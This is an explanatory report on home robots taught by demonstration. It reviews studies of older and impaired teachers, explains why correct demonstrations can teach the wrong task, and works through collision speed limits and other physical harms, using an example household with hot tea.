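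*How to Train Your Robots?* (2025) compared kinesthetic teaching with two forms of teleoperation, a virtual-reality controller and a SpaceMouse (a desktop knob that the user pushes and twists). The two forms of teleoperation did not differ significantly. All 12 participants were computer science or engineering students aged 19 to 29, and half considered themselves experts in training robot policies.

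*How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) compares hand-guiding, a joystick and hand gestures by whether the robot can replay the recorded task under the same conditions, but does not test replay under changed conditions. It also cites an earlier comparison in which a gamepad improved some measures of demonstration quality but took longer than moving the arm by hand. A slower method might still be better for Ana if she can use it sitting down and away from the arm.

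### Older teachers

Hedlund-Botti, Seelam and colleagues had older and younger adults teach a robot by demonstration (*Developing Design Guidelines for Older Adults with Robot Learning from Demonstration*, 2024). The older adults were significantly more critical of the robot's performance and found the teaching process less usable.

A critical teacher could be an advantage if criticism leads to another demonstration or to stopping the robot, but it may not lead to either. *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) found that older adults' trust in physically assistive robots withstood errors better than younger adults' trust did. Older participants tended to judge the robot on things unrelated to its performance. Teachers can still be critical, since a person can think a robot did badly and still trust it. Ana, for example, might complain about a spill and use the robot again the next day. People may also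 judge a robot they have taught differently from one taught by someone else.

*Better Apprenticeship Learning with LLM Explanations* (2024) cites earlier work in which older people teaching robots wanted to better understand what the robot needed from them and how to provide it. The paper proposes using a language model to explain what the policy has learned, but demonstrates this only in Wumpus World, a simple grid game. Botti's dissertation, *Improving Learning from Demonstration in Real-World Scenarios* (2024), concludes that users need more feedback from the robot when it fails. Its studies included carers as well as older and younger teachers.

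The most direct evidence on older people teaching robots at home comes from *Older Adults' Expectations, Experiences, and Preferences in Programming Physical Robot Assistance* (Ajaykumar, Pineda and Huang, 2023). The researchers took a robot arm on a wheeled table to homes around Baltimore. Eleven people aged 67 to 94 either taught it chores they had chosen or watched a partner do so. The chores included dusting a table, fetching a cup and loading a dish rack.

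The participants used a commercial system based on *waypoints*. The teacher moves the arm to each position in turn and saves it on a laptop, and the software calculates the path between the positions. The researchers counted 46 difficulties caused by the system's poor usability, 44 related to ageing and 16 due to unfamiliarity.

Participants most often had difficulty remembering the sequence of steps, a problem the researchers recorded 21 times. It affected eight of the 11 participants, although none reported a cognitive condition. Some of the forgetting may have come from using the system for the first time. With waypoints, a forgotten step can change where the arm goes. If Ana moves the arm over the sugar bowl but forgets to save that position, the software may calculate a path straight through the bowl.

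Moving the robot's arm was tiring. One participant breathed heavily while guiding it, and one couple sat down or took breaks. The husband in that couple also moved the objects closer to the robot by hand, which is understandable but changes the task. If Ana did the same with the mug, the robot would learn from a kitchen rearranged to make teaching less tiring, but would later have to work in the kitchen as it usually is.

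Although some participants disliked the effort, several found the teaching fun, and a 74-year-old who enjoyed the mental challenge would have changed nothing about the method. But all of them considered speech the most familiar way to instruct a robot.

### Teachers with impairments

Ajaykumar and colleagues excluded people whose mobility was too restricted to manoeuvre the arm, so their study can't show how well such people teach. A few participants had milder limitations. A 79-year-old with macular degeneration, an eye disease that damages central vision, had trouble seeing the screen and keyboard, and a researcher operated the laptop on his instructions. A woman with limited wrist movement struggled with the gripper buttons on the arm. The 94-year-old participant chose not to guide the arm, because she thought it required more mobility than she had.

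This evidence is thin because it comes from individual cases rather than a comparison, and researchers helped in at least one of them. The list of difficulties does not mention tremor, and the screening would have excluded most people with paralysis.

Waypoints have a clear advantage for someone with a tremor like Ana's, because her shaking would matter only when she saved a position, whereas a continuous recording would contain it throughout. But she would lose control of the path between waypoints, including the detour she makes around Luis's knees. Testing whether this trade-off is worthwhile would require people who have tremors, since neither steady-handed students nor healthy 70-year-olds can represent them.

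### Teaching on someone else's behalf

The 94-year-old participant's husband wondered about people who, like Ana with hot tea, can no longer do the task themselves: "how are they going to show the robot?" Their building has roughly 100 residents, mostly older adults, and he estimated that at most five could program the arm. Other participants said they would ask their children.

One answer is to let a relative or carer teach as a proxy. In this couple, the husband guided the arm while his wife watched. He said that if they owned such a robot, he would program the movements and she would decide which objects it should use, and when and where. This division makes sense because the person who will live with the result still makes those choices without having to move the arm. Couples who worked together also reminded each other of steps and caught each other's mistakes. Ana could make the choices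 while Mara guided the arm, but Luis might not be able to explain what he wants or notice that the others have misunderstood him.

Professionals can be effective proxies if the system gives them suitable building blocks. *TAILORED Training for Independent Living through Observant Robots and Design* (2021) describes JESSIE, a system with which clinicians created personalised robot treatments for people with mild cognitive impairment. They worked quickly and without error, but they specified the robot's behaviour at a high level instead of demonstrating it, and the software generated the control code. The treatments were also for cognitive rehabilitation, so the result is weak evidence of whether a nurse could teach a robot arm to bring a cup to someone's mouth.

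*Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for a more direct test but contains no results. People who care for older adults will teach two robot arms in the Aware Home, a research house at Georgia Tech. The team will recruit doctors, nurses and therapists, as well as relatives, friends and neighbours who are in contact with an older person at least once a month. None will have a background in robotics or computer science.

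Each carer in the full programme will make three visits. On the first, they will try to divide tasks into skills, then watch videos of an expert dividing and demonstrating the same tasks. On the second, they will teach new tasks with replay, augmented-reality preview and language-model advice. On the third, they will choose and teach tasks of their own. Another group will skip the first visit so that the researchers can see whether the training adds anything to the feedback. The researchers planned several visits because of earlier evidence that people get better at kinesthetic teaching over several sessions.

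This plan addresses several weaknesses of the team's earlier experiment with 48 young adults. The teachers will be people who might plausibly do the job, and no robotics expert will coach them live. They will eventually have to describe their own tasks to the language model, which will ask questions until the description is detailed enough.

The researchers will measure task completion, usability, trust, workload, and the gap between predicted and actual performance, but they do not list injuries or near misses. Only the person who taught the robot will predict its performance, but if Mara taught the tea task and then went home, Ana would have to judge whether the arm was doing what Mara had intended.

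## Why can correct demonstrations teach the wrong task?

Suppose Ana teaches the tea task perfectly. She spills nothing, names the right reference object, and always puts the mug where Luis can reach it. The robot can still learn something she didn't mean. This problem is called *misgeneralised intent*. The robot reproduces the demonstrations, but when conditions change, it pursues something other than what the teacher meant. The problem is hard to notice because the intended task and the wrong one produce the same movements as long as the room stays as it was during teaching.

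Correct demonstrations may fit more than one goal. The robot's policy may depend on a cue that has nothing to do with the task, such as the colour of a blanket. The teacher may be following a rule that the demonstrations never show. A robot that has learned the right goal can still fail to reach it, because small errors can grow as it carries out the task.

### Ambiguous goals

Ana puts the mug on the same spot on the side table all three times, out of habit. She only wants Luis to be able to reach his tea, and four spots on the table would do equally well. Imagine a learning program that considers just two readings of her demonstrations:

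- H₁: put the mug on exactly this spot.
- H₂: put the mug on any of the four spots within Luis's reach.

Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two readings once the program has the demonstrations, D:

P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D) = [P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

If the program starts by assigning both hypotheses equal probability, the last factor is 1. H₁ predicts this spot every time, so P(D | H₁) is 1. If the program treats Ana's choices as random samples from the four spots, H₂ gives this spot a probability of 1/4 on each trip, so P(D | H₂) is (1/4)³ = 1/64. The odds are therefore 64 to 1 in favour of the wrong reading, a probability of about 98.5%. A fourth identical trip would raise the odds to 256 to 1.

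A single different demonstration can undo this. If Ana moves Luis's chair to the window and puts the mug on the sill beside it, that placement has probability 0 under H₁, so the demonstration refutes H₁ no matter how often she used the old spot.

A program that allows for human error needs slightly more evidence. If it assumes a 1% chance that Ana would put the mug on that part of the sill by mistake, the odds are still roughly 64 × 0.01 / 0.25, or 2.6 to 1, in favour of the wrong reading. A second demonstration with the chair moved would change the odds to about 10 to 1 in favour of the right one.

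The figure of 64 also depends on treating Ana's choices as independent. If the program assumed that people tend to repeat themselves, only the first trip would count as a choice, and the odds would stay at 4 to 1 however many identical trips followed. A neural network doesn't list readings and calculate their odds, but it has the same problem, because three identical trips contain no information about what Ana would do if the chair moved.

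Real tasks have many more than two possible interpretations. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) studied a robot arm that delivers a coffee mug in a scene with a table, a laptop and a person. It described each path by five features: its distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the mug's orientation. For each feature, the teacher may want more, want less or not care, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible sets of preferences, excluding the case of not caring about any feature. A curved path round the laptop could mean that the teacher wants the arm to avoid the laptop, to stay close to the person, or both.

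### Irrelevant cues

A policy can also depend on a detail that happened to accompany the right action, which researchers call *shortcut learning* or *causal confusion*. If Luis had a red blanket over his knees in all three demonstrations, the robot could learn "go to the red patch" instead of "go to the table beside Luis." Both rules would give the same result until Mara moved the blanket to the sofa.

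Such coincidences are common when there are few demonstrations. Suppose 20 irrelevant details of the living room each vary at random between two states, such as a curtain being open or closed. The chance that a given detail is the same in all three demonstrations is 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4, so on average five of the 20 would accompany every correct action. With ten demonstrations, the average drops to 0.04. Ana would probably record all three trips in one afternoon, when hardly anything in the room changes.

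*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of a misleading cue on a real robot arm. The arm had to take a book off a shelf by pulling it out horizontally or, if another book lay on top, vertically. The training demonstrations were all successful and split equally between the two movements, but each movement appeared more often with a particular background colour. When tested against the white background, which had mostly accompanied horizontal pulling, the trained policy succeeded in 11 of 25 attempts. It often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, causing that book to fall.

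The team next estimated how much each demonstration had contributed to the successes and failures. They used an *influence function*, which approximates how the success rate would change if training gave a demonstration slightly more weight. The estimates identified horizontal pulls against a white background as the cause of the failures. After the team used these estimates to rebalance the data, success rose to 84%. A rival method attributed the failures to the stacked book, which was present in them but hadn't caused them.

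This repair depends on data that a household won't have. Agia and colleagues collected 120 to 160 demonstrations per task, some of which showed the less common combinations of colour and movement. If Luis's blanket is red in all of Ana's demonstrations, she has no examples of other colours with which to rebalance the data. She would also have to let the robot fail repeatedly to find out which demonstrations caused the failures.

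Removing an irrelevant object can be as harmful as adding one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, trained a simulated two-armed robot to pick up a red cube and pass it from one gripper to the other. Six other cubes, irrelevant to the task, always lay in the same places. The robot succeeded 89% of the time with those cubes present and 23% after the researchers removed them. It still touched the red cube in 87% of attempts, but lifted it in only 54%. A person would expect a clear table to make the job easier, so if Mara tidied up before the robot brought the tea, she would not suspect that she had made the robot less reliable.

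The researchers' remedy, Causal-ACT, hides random parts of the processed camera image during training. It then runs the robot with different parts hidden and keeps whichever selection earns the most reward. The robot's success rate without the extra cubes rose to 82%. The search needs many trial runs and an automatic score for each. These are easy to get in a simulator but not in Ana's living room.

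### Small errors that grow

A robot can also fail even when it has the right goal and ignores the blanket. Behaviour cloning trains it on situations that Ana's movements produced, but when the robot performs the task, its own movements produce the next situation, so the robot itself causes a distribution shift. After a small drift, its next movement is more likely to be wrong, which makes it drift further.

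Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how bad this can get. In the notation of Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, it is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J(π*) is the total cost when the teacher performs the task once, and J(π) is the total cost when the robot does. Each decision has a cost between 0 and 1. T is the number of decisions, and ε is the chance that the robot chooses differently from the teacher in a situation that the teacher's behaviour would produce.

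Ana's trip takes 40 seconds, so at ten decisions a second T is 400. If the robot is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, ε is 0.001. It would average Tε = 0.4 errors per trip if errors did not affect later decisions. The bound allows an extra cost of T²ε = 160, equivalent to getting 160 of the 400 decisions completely wrong. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, a 2020 paper on the same bound, attributes the squared T to the inability to get back on track after a mistake. A robot that never recovered from its first mistake would go astray on 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 33%, of its trips.

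Ross and colleagues showed that the extra cost can be much smaller if mistakes are recoverable and the teacher stays involved. Their algorithm, DAgger, lets the robot act, records the situations it reaches, has the teacher give the right action for each, and retrains the robot on all the data. The extra cost is then about uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the teacher takes over afterwards. With u = 5, that is 2 instead of 160. But Ana would have to supply the correct arm movement for hundreds of moments in the robot's own trips. The robot would also have to make its mistakes first, which would be safer with an empty mug.

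Later theory is more favourable to plain behaviour cloning in one respect. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed training with the logarithmic loss, in which the network assigns probabilities to actions. They assumed that the teacher always acts the same way in the same situation, that one policy serves for every moment of the task, and that the set of candidate policies includes the teacher's. If the total reward for a rollout lies between 0 and R, the expected shortfall is then at most on the order of

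R · log|Π| / n

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n the number of demonstrations. T does not appear, so a longer task needn't be harder to learn if its total reward stays within the same range. The team's experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game agreed with this.

The result doesn't help much with three demonstrations. If R is 1 for a delivered mug and there are only 1,000 candidate policies, the bound is ln(1,000)/3 ≈ 2.3, ignoring the constant factor. The shortfall can't exceed 1, so this bound guarantees nothing. The bound is even looser for a neural network, which can represent vastly more than 1,000 policies.

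The result also assumes that a program can learn to match the teacher's actions exactly most of the time. That is reasonable for chess moves but not for arm movements, which vary continuously. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that for some tasks the error of a smooth, simple policy grows exponentially with the length of the task, even if the teacher moves smoothly and the physical system settles by itself after a disturbance. For example, a 1-millimetre error that grew by 1% at each of Ana's 400 decisions would exceed 5 centimetres by the end, enough to miss the edge of a small table.

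These are worst cases, and Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways to avoid them. One is *action chunking*, in which the robot carries out several predicted actions before it uses new sensor data. Another is a *diffusion policy*, which produces an action by gradually refining random noise. Both reduced the growth of errors in the team's simulations. Chunking has a drawback near people, though, because a robot that makes ten decisions a second and executes eight at a time doesn't react to its camera for 0.8 seconds. The team also proved that ordinary behaviour cloning works well if the demonstrations are spread out enough. Three trips in which Ana deviates slightly and corrects herself might therefore be more useful to the robot than three identical ones.

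### Prohibitions that nobody demonstrates

Suppose Ana is teaching a robot to carry hot tea by demonstration. She goes around Luis's knees because she would never pass hot tea over his lap, but she hasn't told the robot this, and correct demonstrations never include the mistake. Her path would look the same if she were avoiding the rug or taking the easiest way, so the robot can't tell from the path why she chose it.

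Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe the same difficulty with a coffee cup and a laptop. A teacher concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so it passes the laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the distance doesn't matter or the teacher wasn't paying attention to it. In the paper's model, the probability of a path τ is

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

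where φᵢ measures a feature of the path, such as its distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the teacher cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how much attention the teacher paid to it. The demonstrations depend only on the product βᵢθᵢ. If the teacher doesn't care, θᵢ is 0 and so is the product. If the teacher cares a great deal but paid no attention, βᵢ is 0 and the product is again 0. More demonstrations given in the same inattentive way can't separate the two cases.

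An unstated prohibition is more dangerous than a vague goal because it often concerns a rare event with severe consequences. If the robot learns a different spot from the one Ana meant, Luis may have to stretch for his tea. If it hasn't learned to keep the tea away from people's laps, it may work perfectly for months, until someone turns the chair round and the shortest route passes over Luis.

### Varied demonstrations

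The easiest remedy is to vary the demonstrations in the right ways. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, fine-tuned the vision-language-action model π0 on two sets of recordings. One set paired one object and instruction with one camera position, and the other paired a different object and instruction with another position. When they asked for the second task with the camera in the first position, the robot often did the first task. Its success rate on such swapped combinations was 20%. Adding demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both positions, raised the rate to 75% and eliminated the tendency to do the wrong task.

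Xing and colleagues measure how closely a relevant factor u and an irrelevant factor v go together with the normalised mutual information:

Ī(u, v) = 2 I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

H is the uncertainty about one factor, and I is how much knowing one factor reduces the uncertainty about the other. Suppose Ana demonstrates making tea in daylight and doing laundry by lamplight, three times each. The light then predicts the task perfectly, and Ī is 1. If she gives one of the three demonstrations of each task in the other light, Ī falls to about 0.08. This is a large improvement and takes no extra demonstrations, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot will ignore the light. In the bookshelf experiment, colour and movement usually, but not always, went together, and the policy still relied on colour.

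More varied training data can also make the problem worse. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position, a smaller model's success on new combinations dropped to zero. The extra views gave the model more ways to recognise the task without using the instruction. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) states that more data helps only if it introduces the relevant variation.

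The cube experiment supports this. Chen and colleagues also trained the robot on scenes with extra cubes. When there were always six, in varying colours and positions, the robot succeeded on the empty table 34% of the time. When the number varied evenly from one to six, it succeeded 91% of the time, although no training scene had an empty table. Ana can move the chair, take away the blanket and switch on the lamp, but she has to guess which changes matter and has only a few demonstrations in which to make them.

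### Questions and spoken explanations

A robot could spare her some of this guessing by asking, "Does it have to be this spot, or anywhere Luis can reach?" Her answer would settle where the mug can go just as well as a demonstration with the chair moved, and it would take less effort.

Merker and colleagues' system, ASQ, chooses its questions by comparing the demonstrations. Features that the teacher controls carefully vary much less between demonstrations than features the teacher neglects. ASQ compares the observed variation with simulated examples, picks the features that the teacher most likely neglected, and names them in a template sentence, for example saying that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop. The teacher then gives more demonstrations with those features in mind, and ASQ weights the new demonstrations more heavily for those features.

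The researchers tested such questions with 12 people, who guided a real arm by hand. When the robot named the feature, the learned preferences improved by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. The preferences became slightly worse when the robot only asked for more demonstrations (−0.018) or first showed what it had learned (−0.016). People who watched the robot often misjudged which feature it had got wrong.

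The benefit came largely from the weighting. Each participant tried all three kinds of request. Without the weighting, the result after the robot named the feature was −0.017, no better than after the other two requests. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three, the differences were no longer statistically significant. A real robot could justify the weighting only if it had asked about the feature, so the question is still useful. But the test favoured the method, because the robot always named the right feature and the researchers had told participants beforehand to keep the mug away from people and the laptop.

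ASQ would not generate a question about the distance to Luis's lap if he always sits in the same place and Ana always takes the same route. The distance would barely vary, so ASQ would infer that Ana was controlling it carefully. ASQ also uses a language model to shorten the list of possible questions. The model is instructed to keep a feature only if ignoring it would *commonly* lead to a clearly bad outcome, and to drop it in unclear cases. This saves the teacher time, but it could remove a feature that causes rare but serious harm when ignored.

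Other research deals with ambiguous instructions rather than ambiguous demonstrations. The robot in *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) asks one to three rounds of questions to clarify a vague request. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) has the robot ask about the one visible attribute that best divides the possible objects, on the grounds that people find such questions easier to answer. "The blue mug or the white one?" would suit Ana better than an open question. But the robot can ask only about alternatives it already considers possible, so it can't ask about laps if they aren't among them.

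Ana could also explain the task aloud while she demonstrates it. Many older people find speech the most familiar way to instruct a robot. In Hwang and colleagues' system, a language model reads the instruction and marks which parts of the scene matter. Training then penalises changes in the learned preferences when an irrelevant part of the scene changes. An earlier method that used the instruction without these marks needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to perform as well.

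People often leave things out when they speak, so the team also tested fragments such as "Stay away" or "Table". The language model compared each demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and suggested possible meanings for the fragment. The right meaning was among them 76.4% of the time. The researchers generated these fragments with a program, and real speech is likely to be messier.

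The language model recognised all the relevant parts of the scene when given clear instructions, and 88% of them when given clarified fragments. This figure matters more for safety because leaving out a person's position could cause a burn, whereas considering the laptop unnecessarily may cause a detour. The remedy also relies on Ana saying what matters, and she is unlikely to mention laps because every human helper she has had already knew that they matter.

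### Learning what is forbidden

A program can sometimes infer a prohibition from the routes a teacher avoids. Suppose Ana can take two equally short routes from the counter to the table, one of which crosses Luis's lap, and she takes the clear route on all three trips. If she had no rule about laps, she would take the clear route half the time, so the probability of three clear trips would be (1/2)³ = 1/8. If she had a rule against crossing laps, the probability would be 1. The odds that she has the rule are therefore 8 to 1 if both possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand. The odds would be higher if the route across Luis's lap were clearly shorter, because Ana would then have taken a detour three times.

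If Luis's chair stands in a corner where no sensible route crosses his lap, teachers with and without the rule behave identically. The odds stay at 1 to 1, and the robot learns nothing about laps from any number of trips. Even where the odds are 8 to 1, the robot still has to work out what the rule covers. Ana might be avoiding Luis's knees, the footstool or the edge of the rug. Her rule might apply just to hot drinks or to anything heavy, and to Luis alone or to Mara as well.

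The manufacturer could instead build the prohibition into the robot before sale. Ana would then not have to demonstrate it, though the robot would have to recognise a lap and a hot drink. This works for dangers common to most homes, but not for dangers specific to one home, such as a table with a loose leg.

### Does pretraining solve the problem?

The best argument that training on more data helps is that it can improve the odds before the first demonstration. The program in the tea example gave equal odds to "exactly this spot" and "anywhere within reach". A model trained on recordings from thousands of rooms should favour "within reach" from the start, because people rarely care about the exact spot. If it starts at 1,000 to 1 in favour of "within reach", Ana's three identical trips reduce the odds only to 1,000/64, or about 16 to 1, and the robot still gets the task right. Training could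 also supply prohibitions, since the text such models learn from contains many warnings about hot drinks and laps.

Some results support this. Hwang and colleagues' language model correctly interpreted most one- and two-word instructions. Manufacturers can also remove misleading patterns from the training data. Xing and colleagues note that the makers of the newer models π0.5 and Gemini Robotics mostly avoided the large, patchy public collection that earlier models relied on, and used carefully controlled data instead. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran or compiled tests showing that pretrained models already ignore some irrelevant changes (*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*). The table gives success rates in simulation; DILL is the team's own method.

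| Model | Original scenes | New background | New lighting | Sensor noise | Changed camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3% | 93.6% | 76.8% | 49.9% | 10.4% |
| UniVLA | 95.5% | 81.0% | 69.0% | 21.2% | 1.8% |
| DILL | 81.6% | 70.0% | 69.4% | 68.7% | 68.4% |

OpenVLA-OFT performs almost as well against a new background but fails nine times in ten when the camera's viewpoint changes. This is a serious weakness for a robot on wheels, which sees the side table from a slightly different place on every trip. DILL trains the policy to predict a description of the next few moments that stays the same when the view, lighting or background changes. The resulting policy succeeds less often than OpenVLA-OFT in the original scenes, but its success rate drops far less when the scenes change.

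Kim and colleagues also deliberately linked tasks to camera views during training, then swapped the views. The vision-language-action model on which they built DILL never completed the task it was given, and frequently did the one previously paired with the view. π0 showed the same pattern. DILL succeeded 58% of the time and rarely did the wrong task. Robots using either of the other two models often carried out the wrong task competently, which is harder for a bystander to recognise as a failure than a robot stopping or fumbling because a new view has confused it.

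Pretraining also doesn't ensure that a robot picks the safer of two correct methods. In another experiment by Agia and colleagues, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations showed it sliding the bin, and one third showed it lifting the bin into place. The team then shifted the weight inside the bin, which the camera couldn't detect, and sliding became unreliable. A policy trained only on this task always slid the bin and failed every time. π0, which had extensive pretraining, also did significantly better after the team selected its demonstrations. A home robot could face a similar hidden change if it was taught with an empty mug and later had to handle a full one.

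The researchers designed these experiments to provoke failure, and some of the models are already old. The newest models may do better, particularly if given a demonstration as a prompt. But the version of SimpleICL that reached for an object's old position did so even with such a prompt. A language model that can state that tea shouldn't be passed over a lap is little use to Luis unless that rule affects how the arm moves. In the tests by Xing and Kim and their colleagues, the robots received the right instruction in words but often followed the camera view instead.

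## What physical harm can a taught robot do?

A robot can injure someone by competently carrying out the wrong task or by doing exactly the task Ana meant. The table groups the main harms by how they happen and separates those any home robot with an arm can cause from those a resident's teaching adds.

| Harm | Any home robot | Added by a resident's teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Impact and clamping | The arm hits Luis's chest or traps his hand against the table | Speeds copied from a person, whose arm is lighter |
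| Falls | Ana trips over the base, or the robot topples | Routes and stopping places chosen without a safety assessment |
| Burns and cuts | The robot spills a drink or breaks a glass | Hot or sharp objects the manufacturer never tested |
| Choking, skin and joint injuries | Possible if the product is meant for feeding or dressing | The same contact from a robot designed only to fetch things |
| Wrong item | The robot brings the wrong bottle | A medicine routine based on where a box usually stands |
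| Indirect damage | The robot blocks a doorway | New chores involving taps, hobs or outside doors |
| Injury to the teacher | None | Fingers caught, or a fall, while guiding the arm |

### Impact and clamping

Engineers use a simple collision model to work out how fast a robot may move near people. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive it step by step. The robot is a mass m_R moving at speed v, the body part is a mass m_H at rest, and the flesh between them is a spring of stiffness k. On contact the spring compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up. The force peaks when both are moving at the same speed. By then, the kinetic energy that the two masses have lost is stored in the spring:

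½μv² = F²/2k, where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

F is the peak force and μ is called the *reduced mass*. Setting F to the highest permitted force gives the highest permitted speed:

v_max = F_max / √(μk)

The usual values come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that work beside people. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, list a force limit of 140 newtons (N) for the chest, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and an effective mass of 40 kg. The 140 N limit is for clamping. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, doubles it to 280 N for a brief impact. If the robot's effective mass is 10 kg, μ is 8 kg and

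v_max = 280 / √(8 × 25,000) ≈ 0.63 m/s

This is a slow walking pace. At that speed, the chest tissue absorbs about 1.6 joules.

The calculation assumes that the person can move back. Luis is sitting in an armchair. If its back stops him from moving, m_H is in effect infinite, so μ equals the robot's 10 kg. With the clamping limit of 140 N, the permitted speed drops to 0.28 m/s. Zanella and colleagues recommend calculating trapped contact this way, whereas ISO/TS 15066 lowers the force limit for clamping but leaves the masses in the model unchanged.

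The same calculation for other body parts, again with a 10 kg robot, gives these maximum speeds:

| Body part | Free to move back | Trapped |
|---|---|---|
| Chest | 0.63 m/s | 0.28 m/s |
| Hand | 1.36 m/s | 0.16 m/s |
| Lower leg | 0.36 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| Face | 0.14 m/s | 0.08 m/s |

A free hand can withstand a fast knock because it is light and gets pushed aside. If Luis's hand is lying on the side table where the robot is about to put the mug, the permitted speed is less than an eighth of that for a free hand. The face has the lowest limits, partly because DGUV allows no extra force for brief contact there. DGUV advises arranging the workplace so that the robot can't touch anyone's head.

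The robot's effective mass is uncertain too. ISO/TS 15066 estimates it as half the mass of the moving parts plus whatever the robot is carrying. Zanella and colleagues note that this estimate is often too cautious, but that the true mass is higher in some arm positions. The calculated speed is then too high.

### Whose pain sets the limits?

According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, the limits are meant to keep a collision below the onset of pain or, depending on the risk, of swelling or minor bruising. The pressure limits matter most for edges and points, while the separate limits on total force matter most for blunt surfaces.

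The pressure limits come from an experiment on 100 volunteers, whom DGUV describes as healthy and aged 18 to 66. A device pressed on each of 29 places on the body until the volunteer felt pain. The limit for each place is the third quartile of the results, so about three quarters of the volunteers felt pain at or below it.

DGUV instead took the force limits, including the one behind the 0.63 m/s, from a review of 180 publications on injuries, and considers them sufficiently cautious. But Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, called most of the specification's limits provisional. In their own tests, a pendulum struck volunteers who wore sleep masks and headphones so that they couldn't brace themselves. Physicians screened out anyone with a condition that might put them at risk. They also ruled out all tests on the neck muscle, because pressure on the nerves there could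 make a volunteer lose consciousness and fall. ISO/TS 15066 nevertheless sets a force limit of 150 N for the neck. According to Zanella and colleagues, the 2025 revision of the main industrial robot standard adopted the specification's limits unchanged.

Ana and Luis are each older than all 100 volunteers or close to the top of their age range, and neither is in good health. A later study of robot contact, *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds in Physical Contact Situations*, accepted only people aged 19 to 59 and excluded those with diabetes, high blood pressure, a past stroke or a disease of the muscles or bones. Pain limits varied widely among the 40 men who completed it and differed with age and body mass index.

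Older people don't necessarily feel pain at lower pressures than younger people do. *Pressure and cold pain threshold reference values in a pain-free older adult population* compared people aged 50 to 70 with adults in their early twenties. The younger group was more sensitive to pressure at the neck, and the younger women were also more sensitive at the back. There was no such difference at the leg or wrist. However, another sample of people aged 50 to 80 was more sensitive at some of these places than the study's older group.

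Industrial limits rely on pain starting well before injury, so a higher pain threshold wouldn't make an older person safer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues note in *Research status of elderly-care robots and safe human-robot interaction methods* (2023) that frail older people often have osteoporosis and weak muscles. Skin also becomes thinner and tears more easily with age. If bone and skin weaken while sensitivity to pressure stays the same or declines, the gap between pain and injury shrinks. Someone with dementia may also be slow to pull away or unable to say that something hurts.

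One response is to lower the force limit. Because speed is proportional to force in the formula, halving the chest limit to 140 N halves the permitted speed to 0.31 m/s, or 0.14 m/s if the person is trapped. Halving is only an illustration, because none of these studies measured how much force is safe for a 79-year-old with fragile bones. The right reduction could be larger, or different for each part of the body.

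### Falls

A collision too gentle to hurt can still knock someone over. Suppose a 30-kilogram robot, about the weight of NEO, rolls into a standing person's thigh. The specification gives the thigh a mass of 75 kg, the whole body's weight, because a standing person can't quickly move a leg out of the way. The table's other values for the thigh allow the robot to travel at about 0.4 m/s, and a collision at that speed would set the person moving at roughly 0.12 m/s. A healthy worker would take a step back, but Ana might not manage to, and the formula doesn't account for balance. DGUV's guidance requires that a robot not knock its operator over, but it is for industrial workplaces and excludes household robots.

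The robot could also fall on someone. If a 30-kilogram humanoid topples and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 235 joules, roughly 150 times the energy in the chest calculation. Only part of that energy would reach a person underneath, but even a small part would exceed the limit. A low, heavy base makes toppling less likely, although people can trip over it.

People may also fall because they rely on the robot. If Ana loses her balance beside it, she might grab its arm, which may be too light to support her or may keep moving. A robot can also pull someone over, such as when its gripper catches on a sleeve or Luis won't let go of the mug.

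### Hot, sharp and wrong objects

Freshly made tea is usually hotter than 150°F (about 66°C). The US Consumer Product Safety Commission warns that water at that temperature can cause third-degree burns in most adults within two seconds.

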